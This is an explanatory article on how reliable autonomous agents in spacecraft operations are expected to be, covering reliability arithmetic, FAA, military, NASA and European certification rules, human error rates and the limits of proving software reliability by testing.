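# How reliable autonomous agents in space operations are expected to be, and how operators' expectations shape design and certification

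## What reliability means for an agent that helps run a spacecraft

An autonomous agent in space operations is software, or a machine controlled by software, that chooses and carries out actions within the authority people have given it. These agents drive rovers on Mars, select targets for scientific instruments and respond to faults on board. Operators are the people who direct or supervise them: flight controllers on the ground, staff who run satellite constellations and the sensors that track objects in orbit, and astronauts who look after the systems around them. Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Operators have views on how high that probability should be, and those views affect which agents fly and how much the agents may decide. Both the word "expect" and a figure like "99% reliable" can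 mean very different things.

### Automation and autonomy

NASA distinguishes automation from autonomy. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) quotes a NASA definition of automation as running a system through a pre-planned set of instructions, such as a timed list of commands. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach its goals while operating "independently of external control". Autonomy often builds on automation, and it may use artificial intelligence but doesn't have to.

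*Autonomous Systems*, a NASA overview (Fong, 2018), uses the A-Train, a group of Earth-observing satellites that follow one another along the same orbital track, as an example of automation. Its example of autonomy is the Curiosity rover on Mars, because the rover can drive from point to point using stereo cameras and an onboard path planner. The planner can search for a route around a rock, which a fixed list of wheel commands cannot do.

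People often use "autonomy" more loosely than this. A review of past missions in *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) found that much of what the space industry calls autonomy has been either partial or "scripted", meaning that the craft executes a pre-written command by itself. Ground crews supervised all the missions, and nearly all the designs let people intervene. NASA's definitions class a scripted craft as automated rather than autonomous. The distinction matters for reliability because engineers can check a script line by line before launch, whereas an agent's choices depend on what it encounters when it arrives.

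### The work on the ground, and why some of it is moving on board

Astronauts on the International Space Station rely on many people on Earth. In the front room of mission control, 15 to 20 specialists monitor data, command the vehicle and oversee the crew's work, and supporting rooms bring the daytime total above 80 (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*). The astronauts typically have no access to the data these specialists monitor. Controllers follow the crew's procedures live, often saying the steps aloud, and the crew commonly waits to hear from them before continuing.

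That description of procedures comes from *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, by Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, which also counts how often crews have needed help from the ground. Significant anomalies that called for urgent diagnosis by ground experts occurred on the station an average of 1.7 times a year over its lifetime, and three or four times a year when it was new. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control to deal with a significant anomaly. No one had planned for these events, so even with a longer list of prepared commands, someone would still have had to work out what to do.

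Distance from Earth limits how quickly controllers can help. The signal delay at the station is close to zero. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, but relays and processing add to that, and Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Why Moon and Mars*, warn the astronauts of Artemis, NASA's lunar programme, to expect total delays of up to 14 seconds, compared with about three for Apollo crews. For Mars, Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, put the maximum one-way delay at 22 minutes, while Glaze and colleagues put it at 24. Even with a 22-minute delay, a reply would arrive 44 minutes after a fault happens if the controller responded immediately. When the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, communication stops for nearly two weeks.

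NASA's *2025 Architecture Concept Review* (2025) treats communication delays and blackouts as unavoidable on crewed Mars missions and makes crew and system autonomy a planning priority. Wu and Vera list the capabilities that would have to be available on board in real time: awareness of each system's state, time-critical diagnosis, decision support and help with procedures. Given the technology of 2019, they doubted that designers could fit more than some of mission control's capabilities into a vehicle.

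Robotic craft already operate with the delay. Operators typically send commands to Mars rovers every one to three days, and the rovers must operate on their own in between. The link is also slow. Perseverance, the newer of NASA's two working Mars rovers, receives direct commands from Earth at 160 to 600 bits per second. An agent on board can use everything the cameras record, while a controller on Earth sees only what the rover has had time to send. Onboard software could therefore make some decisions better, as well as sooner, than a person on Earth.

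Near Earth, the pressure for autonomy comes from the number of spacecraft. SpaceX told WFTV that it operates more than 11,000 satellites in its Starlink internet constellation (*SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions*, 2026). In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or one every 76 seconds, up from 148,696 in the previous half-year (Pultarova, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, 2026). No control room could deliberate over each one. SpaceX calls the manoeuvres "automated" in a securities filing that Privett quoted on an astronomy forum (*Reply To*), but the term doesn't specify how much the software decides and how much it only executes. Hobbs and colleagues argue that staffing a control room for each spacecraft cannot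 keep up with the number of spacecraft, so a few operators must supervise many.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

When people quote reliability as a percentage, they tend to leave out the task, the conditions, and the time or number of uses, all of which are part of its definition. Omitting the number of uses causes the most problems.

A demand is an occasion on which the agent must decide or act. If the agent has a probability p of being right on each demand, and the demands are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on the next, then its chance of getting through n demands without error is pⁿ. An agent that is right on 99% of demands has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of getting through 100 demands without error, and about one chance in 23,000 of getting through 1,000.

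| Right on each demand | Chance of no error in 100 demands | Chance of no error in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

An operator who wants a 99% chance of an error-free mission of 1,000 demands needs an agent that errs on about one demand in 100,000. The risk of error also accumulates over time, so a system with a 99% chance of running correctly through any one day has less than a 3% chance of running correctly through a year.

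The same reliability per demand can be acceptable to someone who looks after one satellite and a problem for someone who runs a fleet. If the software behind Starlink's manoeuvres were right 99% of the time, a figure made up for illustration, one of the newer satellites, which average about 46 manoeuvres a year, would have a 63% chance of passing the year without a mistake. Someone who looked after only that satellite might be fairly content, but someone responsible for the whole constellation would face about 11 mistakes a day.

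The assumption that errors are independent is often doubtful, because the condition that causes one error, such as a low sun or a failing sensor, is likely to be present at the next demand too. Suppose an agent faces ten demands a day, fails on all ten on one day in a hundred, and is otherwise perfect. It is also right on 99% of demands, but its chance of getting through 100 demands without an error is 0.90, compared with 0.37 if errors were independent. When it does fail, however, it fails ten times in a row. Whether this pattern is preferable depends on whether anyone can step in after the first error.

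The stated conditions deserve the same care. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from workshops on how to justify confidence in autonomous systems, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, including the environment and faults its makers assumed. For example, a success rate measured on flat ground in good light is weak evidence of how well an agent will perform on sand at dusk.

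### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Even a fully specified error rate doesn't measure severity, or how bad an error would be. In the Starlink example again, SpaceX moves a satellite when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. These thresholds determine when a satellite should move, not how often the software follows the rule correctly. Suppose again that the software wrongly ignored 1% of the half-year's 207,152 cases, or about 2,070 encounters. If each carried a collision risk of 3 in 10 million, the chance that any led to a collision would be about 1 in 1,600. If each carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be nearly 1 in 5. The risk differs by a factor of about 300 even though the error rate is the same. Real encounters vary in risk, so neither result estimates the actual danger.

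Safety engineers therefore rate severity and probability separately and then combine them. The US military standard that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce has four severity categories. "Negligible" covers a loss below $100,000 or an injury that causes no lost workdays. "Catastrophic" covers a death or a loss of $10 million or more. That puts the loss of an expensive uncrewed probe in the same category as the death of an astronaut, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hold an agent to a stricter standard when a crew is aboard. NASA avoids this problem by scoring human safety, assets, performance, schedule and cost on separate scales.

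In the NASA probability scale that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the lowest of five bands, "not likely", runs from zero to 20%, so it includes both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Such wide bands may be useful for ranking a project's risks, but they cannot distinguish an agent that operators would accept near a crew from one that they would not.

### Three meanings of "expect"

Hobbs and colleagues summarise earlier work on aerospace automation in which operators expect the automation to perform acceptably, engineers expect people to use it as designed, and managers expect it to meet the needs of the mission. The operators' expectation could be a prediction that the automation will perform acceptably or a requirement that it do so.

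An operator's "expected reliability" can mean the reliability the operator predicts an agent will have or the reliability the operator insists it must have. A survey of astronauts can record either one, depending on the wording of the question. A reliability requirement differs from both because it is a binding, checkable statement of the reliability a system must reach.

Suppose an agent drives a lunar rover. An operator who has watched it in trials predicts that it will complete 97% of drives without error, but would insist on 99% before letting it drive unwatched. The written requirement is that 99.5% of the agent's path choices be right. A typical drive involves 20 of these choices, so an agent that only just met the requirement would finish about 90% of its drives without error (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90, again assuming independence). This makes the requirement much the weakest of the three, even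 though it has the highest percentage. The agent could pass certification, the formal judgement that a system is fit for its stated use, but perform worse than the operator predicted and then go unused because it fell short of the 99% the operator insists on.

The agent's actual reliability is separate from all of these numbers, and people can only estimate it. An operator's prediction may be low because the agent is poor or because the operator has seen too little of a good one. The reliability an operator requires depends instead on how much damage an error would do and whether anyone could correct it in time.

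### Trust and how it goes wrong

Trust is an operator's willingness to depend on an agent when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Trustworthiness is how well the agent actually performs, given the authority it holds and the consequences of its actions. Software that picks a dull rock for one observation in a hundred may be trustworthy for choosing rocks, but software with the same error rate is not trustworthy enough to control a docking manoeuvre. Designers can reduce the consequences of errors without making them rarer, for example through runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

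An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's performance in the situation at hand. Researchers call it misuse when an operator trusts the agent too much and relies on it where it performs badly, and disuse when an operator trusts it too little and rejects it where it would have done the job.

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* treats overconfidence in autonomous technology as worse than underconfidence, because overconfidence puts immature technology in charge of critical tasks and raises the risk of failure, while underconfidence mainly wastes resources. That seems right where a competent person can take over. It is less convincing 22 light-minutes from Earth, where the alternative to an agent's diagnosis may be a diagnosis by a tired crew of four, or none at all.

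The words "in the situation at hand" also rule out calibrating trust to an average. Suppose a rover's hazard detector makes no errors in ordinary light but misjudges one scene in five when the sun is low, and 5% of its scenes have low sun. Its overall reliability is 99% per demand. An operator who knows only that figure and relies on the detector everywhere will misuse it when the sun is low. An operator who watches it in low sun and switches it off permanently loses a detector that makes no errors in the other 95% of scenes.

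## The reliability that official requirements already demand

Government agencies and standards bodies specify how much failure they will tolerate, and a system that does not meet their requirements may not fly. Their standards and regulations are evidence of what institutions expect, in the sense of what they insist on. The clearest number among them applies to a machine designed to destroy a rocket.

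### The computer that can end a launch

When a rocket strays towards people, a flight safety system ends the flight, for example by setting off explosive charges or shutting down the engines. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watches the tracking data and sends the command. In an autonomous flight safety system, a computer on the rocket compares the flight with limits that engineers set before launch and issues the irreversible command itself, without human confirmation.

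The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches in the United States, regulates these systems under section 450.145 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text in force in August 2026, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, requires "a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence". The system may fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and the method used to establish that bound must give a true bound at least 95 times in 100. Showing this by testing alone would take nearly 3,000 tests without a failure, and the rule calls for design work and analysis as well as testing.

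Suppose a rocket goes off course on one flight in 50. If its flight safety system fails one time in 1,000 when needed, it will fail to stop an off-course rocket once in 50,000 flights.

The FAA applies the 99.9% figure separately to the equipment on the vehicle and to any equipment elsewhere. If a system has both parts, each just meets the figure, and they fail independently, the system would work on about 99.8% of demands (0.999²). A system entirely on the rocket has only one part, so it must work on 99.9%. On paper, moving the whole decision on board therefore halves the permitted failure rate.

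Whether a rocket needs a system this reliable depends on "conditional expected casualties", the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured if a particular failure happened. An FAA notice reproduced on FR Tracker calls the upper reliability tier "highly reliable" and the lower one "reduced reliability".

| Expected casualties if the failure happens | What the FAA requires |
|---|---|
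| Above 0.01 | A flight safety system with 0.999 design reliability at 95% confidence |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | A flight safety system in which no credible fault can increase the risk to the public; no reliability figure |
| Below 0.001 | No flight safety system for this purpose |

FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021) points out that even in the bottom row, a launch company may choose to fit a system to meet other safety criteria. In the middle row, the company must still test its design under conditions harsher than those it predicts for the flight.

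The casualty figure is conditional, meaning that it assumes the failure has happened, so a failure's rarity doesn't relax the requirement. A failure that would cause 0.05 casualties on average and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on a given flight contributes five expected casualties per million flights, a twentieth of what the FAA allows for a whole launch. If the company relies on ending the flight to control that hazard, it still needs the 0.999 system, because 0.05 is above the 0.01 threshold. The main exception is for a company that persuades the FAA that its vehicle has already demonstrated enough reliability of its own. The older rules made no such distinctions. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort*, a paper about the proposal that replaced them, describes a "one-size-fits-all" demand for a highly reliable system on guided expendable rockets.

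Applying the 0.999 figure to agents in space in general would be a mistake. The destruct computer has a narrow job, with limits set in advance and a single drastic action to take. By NASA's definitions, it is closer to automation than to autonomy, even though it has more power over the vehicle than most agents will have. An agent that diagnoses faults will meet situations that nobody listed beforehand, so a figure of 0.999 means little until someone specifies which situations it covers.

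The FAA itself doesn't extend the figure to software in general. Section 450.141 requires launch companies to grade each piece of safety-related software by how much control it has over hazards to the public and how severe those hazards are. Development and testing must then match the grade. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) sets out this approach for applicants. A team independent of the developers must test any safety-critical software, but the section doesn't specify how often safety-related software may be wrong.

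### Grading software by what it controls

The US military has worked out this kind of grading in more detail in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers systems as varied as trucks, missiles and spacecraft, and the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019) adapts it for military space programmes.

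An amended edition of MIL-STD-882E, Change 1, came out in September 2023, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists it as current. The amendment supported a plan to reduce harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that it might be revised again.

For most hazards, the standard pairs one of the four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, with a probability level. In an appendix's example figures, "frequent" means a probability of at least one in ten, "remote" runs from one in a thousand down to one in a million, and "improbable" means anything below that. A table then assigns each pair a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. A catastrophic hazard is always rated at least medium, however improbable, unless the designers eliminate it.

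The probability that a software function will fail is, according to the standard, "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from the records of thousands of similar valves, but most software is written for one application and has no comparable records. The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has, and combines this with severity to give an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most rigorous work.

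| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in ("autonomous") | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Controls it, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that a person or another system must complete | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Supplies information that influences decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
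| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software belongs there.

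Autonomous control of something that could kill people is therefore assigned index 1. Under this table, adding runtime assurance, a separate monitor that blocks unsafe actions, moves a critical hazard to a less demanding index but leaves a catastrophic one at index 1. For a catastrophic hazard to reach index 2, a person or another system would have to complete each of the agent's commands, with redundant safeguards in place.

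An index of 1 means that the programme must put more resources into checking the design, not that the design is unacceptable. Missing evidence counts as a risk in its own right. The appendix also suggests a way to rate a software defect without probabilities, by counting the independent barriers that remain between the defect and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with no barriers left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

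The same problem arises in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how smaller failures combine into an accident. According to a presentation archived by the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), analysts typically set the probability of software failure to 1. Suppose an accident requires both a wrong action by an agent and the failure of an interlock that fails one time in 1,000. With the agent's failure probability set to 1, the estimated accident probability is one in 1,000. If the agent actually errs on 1% of demands and the two failures are independent, the true probability is one in 100,000. The convention is safe, but it ignores the agent's actual reliability, so improving that from 99% to 99.99% would not change the official estimate.

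The rigour index also measures effort rather than results, so two agents that undergo the same analyses can have very different error rates. The most demanding item on the list, analysis of the code, was designed for programs that people write. When an agent has learned its behaviour from data, most of that behaviour is in numerical weights, and reading the surrounding code reveals little about it.

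### A scale with no room for rare failures

NASA's five-step probability scale has a different weakness, which is that its lowest band reaches up to 20%. Four of the five military levels that Hobbs and colleagues compare with it fit entirely inside that band, and the fifth, "frequent", overlaps it because it begins at 10%. The NASA scale is too coarse to express a reliability requirement for a crewed spacecraft, and NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft work differently.

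### Rules for spacecraft with people on board

NASA must certify a spacecraft as human-rated before it carries a crew for the agency. The technical requirements are in a NASA standard (NASA, 2023) and are unchanged from an earlier directive. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out a closely related list for missions beyond low Earth orbit, although NASA's Orion capsule and Space Launch System rocket remain under the earlier directive.

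Both documents require a programme to meet a limit on the probability of losing the crew, but neither gives a number. NASA sets the limit for each kind of mission. For example, the published limit for the Commercial Crew Program, under which companies fly astronauts to the International Space Station, was 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission.

That limit covers everything that could kill the crew, from debris strikes to parachute failures, so an agent's errors can account for only a small part of it. Even if they could account for all of it, an agent that faced 1,000 demands on which an error would be fatal could err on only about one demand in 270,000. If a backup caught 99 of every 100 errors, the agent could err on one in 2,700 without adding to the crew's risk.

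This arithmetic helps explain why the human-rating rules emphasize failure tolerance, the ability to suffer a failure and carry on. A spacecraft must survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. According to a NASA comparison of successive editions, the 1998 rules required systems to tolerate two faults unless this was impractical, while the 2008 edition lowered the minimum to one and left any further tolerance to be decided by analysis of each design. The current standard warns that extra redundancy adds mass and complexity, which can make the whole system less safe.

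Redundant computers that run the same program can all fail together when they meet the same unexpected condition. Bayt calls this the "most insidious failure mode" and gives programmes three ways to deal with it. The preferred way is a backup that works differently, perhaps with different software, and that fully controls the hazard. If there is enough time before disaster, the programme may instead plan to restart or repair the software. Where neither is feasible, it may ask for an exemption and justify the risk. Running three copies of an autonomous agent and having them vote on each decision therefore offers no protection against a mistake that all three make.

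Bayt's document also requires programmes to divide the loss-of-crew limit into numerical reliability requirements for hardware, in some cases with a confidence limit. Programmes do not have to set a number for software, but they must provide a way to mitigate hazardous behaviour by critical software because, as NASA concedes, it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave hazardously.

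One such safeguard is the crew. Astronauts must be able to override high-level automation, including an automated abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. They must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except during the part of atmospheric ascent when the margins are too tight for manual control to help. Letting them choose from options generated by the guidance software doesn't satisfy the rule.

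Yet the same standard requires automation where a person would be too slow, despite NASA's preference for human control. If the launch vehicle is about to fail catastrophically, the spacecraft must detect this and start the abort automatically. The crew and ground controllers can also start an abort, since they may have information that the computer lacks, but the design must not depend on them reacting in time.

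NASA's human-rating standard and MIL-STD-882E define "autonomous" differently. In the NASA standard, it means able to operate without help from Earth, so a spacecraft flown entirely by its crew would count. In MIL-STD-882E, it means that no one, on Earth or on board, has a planned way to intervene. A deep-space vehicle could therefore meet NASA's requirement for autonomous operation without any software in the military's autonomous category.

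### How European standards grade software

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its software assurance rules sort software into four categories, A to D, by the worst consequence a failure could have. Category A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and the amount of checking decreases from A to D.

The European ECSS scale classes loss of life as catastrophic and loss of the mission as critical, one step lower, whereas the American military scale puts a death and the loss of an expensive craft in the same class. Under ECSS, an agent on an uncrewed probe can therefore face less strict requirements than the same agent on a crewed vehicle, even if the probe cost a billion euros.

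ECSS also makes more allowance for safeguards. If a hardware backup, an operating procedure or a second piece of software can prevent the catastrophe, the developer may put the original software in category B. If the safeguard is software, it has to meet category A. This suits a design in which a small, simple monitor supervises a complicated agent, because the strictest requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers can check more thoroughly.

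ECSS published a machine learning handbook in 2024 with guidance on developing and verifying agents that learn from data. ECSS handbooks are advisory, so a project could ignore this one and still comply with the standards. A customer who wanted a particular success rate from a learned agent would have to write it into the contract.

### How often people get it wrong

A demand for 99.9% reliability seems less severe when compared with how reliably humans would do the same work. NASA's risk analysts must quantify human error because a loss-of-crew estimate has to include mistakes by astronauts and controllers. One of the four methods NASA recommended for this in 2006 is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its evidence comes from nuclear power and general research on human error, not from spaceflight.

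SPAR-H starts from an error probability of 0.001 for carrying out an action and 0.01 for diagnosing a problem. The analyst then multiplies these by factors for the circumstances. Having barely enough time multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10, and extreme stress multiplies it by 5, so together they raise it from 0.01 to 0.5.

By this measure, an agent that misdiagnosed one fault in 20 would err five times as often as a person working in good conditions and a tenth as often as a person in a desperate hurry. The figures are rough and describe a single task, whereas mission control has many people who can catch one another's mistakes. Still, they suggest that the right comparison for an agent depends on the situation. On a quiet day near Earth, the alternative is a rested specialist with colleagues to consult, but in an emergency near Mars it may be someone whose chance of being right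 is no better than even.

The human-rating standard also assumes that operators will make mistakes. A spacecraft must tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even after one of its systems has failed. An agent that issues the wrong command poses a similar problem, and much of the protection that designers already build against operator error would work against it too.

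### Who decides what is acceptable

Most of these requirements are based on the consequences of failure. The FAA considers how many people a falling rocket could hurt, and the military and European schemes depend on how bad the worst outcome would be. None of them starts with how reliable the people who will work with a system want it to be.

Setting these requirements still involves judgement, most visibly in the loss-of-crew limits. According to Bayt, a programme bases its limit on what is achievable, typically by looking at the record of similar systems and perhaps adding a margin for uncertainty. The 1 in 270 limit therefore cannot be deduced from the value of a crew's lives. NASA acknowledges the role of judgement when it defines "risk posture" as the limits of risk that an organisation's leaders are willing to accept, which may shift as their attitudes and priorities change.

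Operators have a more limited say. Under MIL-STD-882E, a representative of the users must formally agree before a programme accepts any risk rated serious or high. At NASA, the director of the Johnson Space Center, home of the astronaut corps and mission control, must agree to an exemption from failure tolerance for a hazard such as a software fault. These procedures let people close to operations refuse a particular risk once engineers have described it, but don't let operators set the success rate that an agent must reach. For most software, no such rate exists.

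## What testing can and cannot demonstrate

When an agency does set a success rate, such as the FAA's 0.999 for flight safety systems, the system has to be shown to meet it. The most direct evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. The required length is easy to calculate, and for very high reliabilities it is longer than any space programme could manage.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

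Suppose an engineer wants to claim that an agent is right on at least 99% of demands. If the agent is actually worse than that, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is less than 0.99ⁿ. The engineer chooses n so that this chance is at most 5%, which means that a substandard agent would slip through no more than one time in 20. More generally, a claim of reliability R at confidence level C requires Rⁿ to be no greater than 1 − C. Solving for n gives

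n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to the next whole number.

| Reliability per demand | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Time at one test an hour, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | Just over a day |
| 0.99 | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |
| 0.999999 | About 3 million | About 340 years |

Giles, an engineer who works on explosive devices, uses the same formula and gets the same 2,995 test firings for a reliability of 0.999.

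When R is close to 1, ln(R) is about −(1 − R), and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the formula reduces to n ≈ 3/(1 − R). By this "rule of three", n tests with no failures show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 3/n. Drug regulators use the rule too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect that never appeared in a trial may still exist, and that the rule gives an upper limit on how common it could be.

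An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before testing.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent with a reliability of exactly 0.999 would pass all 2,995 tests only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to err on only about one demand in 28,000. The engineers can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then they need about 4,740 tests.

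### What eight tests can support

Autonomous agents often undergo few tests with real hardware. Engineers ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests before a neural network steered one small satellite (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*). If a hypothetical agent passed eight such tests, all independent and representative of flight, the results would support a reliability of at least 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69, at 95% confidence. An agent with that reliability would fail nearly a third of the time but still have a one in 20 chance of passing all eight tests.

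Eight tests can be very useful for finding mistakes, which is different from measuring reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates "debug testing", which seeks out difficult cases to expose faults, from "acceptance testing", which estimates how often an agent will fail by sampling the cases it will meet in use. Counting fixed faults is a poor substitute for acceptance testing. Zhao cites a study of large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) adds that searching for failures does not establish the failure rate, whether or not the search finds one.

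### How spaceflight breaks the assumptions

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, come from the conditions of use and involve the same unchanged system throughout.

Independence is doubtful because there are so few flights. A rover may make thousands of decisions, but they all come from one vehicle, with one set of cameras, in one region of Mars. Suppose an agent faces ten demands a day and fails on all ten on one day in a hundred. If its errors were independent, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 demands. Because its failures cluster on bad days, it needs only 30 good days in a row, and the chance of that is 74%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

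To test an agent under the conditions of use, engineers need to know its "operational profile", meaning the situations it will face and how often each occurs. Nobody has that information for the first crewed trip to Mars. Engineers can test difficult cases more often than they occur and then reweight the results, as Zhao notes, but they need the true frequencies to calculate the weights. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a probability model of the operating conditions, from which testers can draw random cases. This makes the assumptions explicit, but if the model omits a condition such as lunar dust, the tests will omit it too.

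Software updates violate the third assumption. Strictly, the count of demands restarts with each update. An agent that faces ten demands a day and is updated every six months completes about 1,800 demands per version, which supports a reliability of no more than 0.998 even if it never fails. Engineers may argue that the old evidence still counts because an update did not change the relevant behaviour. That argument is easier to defend for one corrected line of code than for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change all of the network's weights.

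Someone must also be able to tell whether each action was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses monitors that intervene when autonomous cars are driving. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Operators would face the same problem if an agent abandoned a docking.

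### The case against proving very high reliability by testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from the requirement such systems have usually had to meet, a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours.

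The next premise is that software failures behave like random events. A program may make the same error every time it receives a particular input, but inputs from the outside world are unpredictable. If the probability of an error is p per input, a system that handles K inputs an hour for t hours fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). To keep that probability to 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, the system's average time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

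Butler and Finelli then consider whether engineers could predict high reliability from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the 10⁻⁹ target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

Redundancy does not remove the need for an impossibly long test. Suppose three separately written programs vote, each errs once in a million runs, and their errors are independent. Two or more would then err together only about three times in a trillion runs, but engineers would have to run that same test to confirm that joint errors are this rare. Experiments at lower reliabilities are also evidence against independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors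 than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates an initial belief as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of a failure-free 210-day stay at the space station is about 17%. Raising the chance for the 210-day stay to 99% would take 57 years of operation without a failure.

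A more favourable starting opinion would help, but the observer needs grounds for it, and a good record provides only limited support. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, an observer who began with no opinion of it should put its chance of succeeding again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short.

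These arguments also apply to crewed space missions, even though such missions accept more risk than airliners do. NASA limits the risk of losing the crew on a 210-day station mission to 1 in 270, which averages about seven deadly failures from all causes in ten million hours. If an agent were allowed a tenth of that risk, engineers would need more than 4,600 years of failure-free testing to show with 95% confidence that it stayed within its share. The agent's allowed failure rate is just inside the range that Butler and Finelli considered hopeless to demonstrate by testing.

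Agents that make decisions infrequently are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million. They set this case aside because such systems don't usually work in real time, and they warn that less frequent decisions tend to take longer to compute and check. The case deserves more attention in space, where an agent might plan a rover's activities once a day.

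### What other evidence can add

Most replies to the 1993 papers accept the arithmetic and look for further evidence. *Demonstrating the Safety and Reliability of a New System or Spacecraft* argues that design analyses and reviews should reduce the number of tests, since they give some assurance before testing begins. Conservative Bayesian inference gives cautious credit for such work. The assessor states only the beliefs the evidence justifies, then calculates the lowest confidence that anyone with those beliefs could reach.

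For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that an agent errs on no more than one demand in 10,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it errs on no more than one in 1,000. Under Salako and Muhammad's formula, 830 error-free tests are enough. An assessor who was initially 50% sure would need 3,270, more than the 2,995 required by the ordinary calculation. The reduction in testing therefore depends on whether the design reviews justify 90% confidence.

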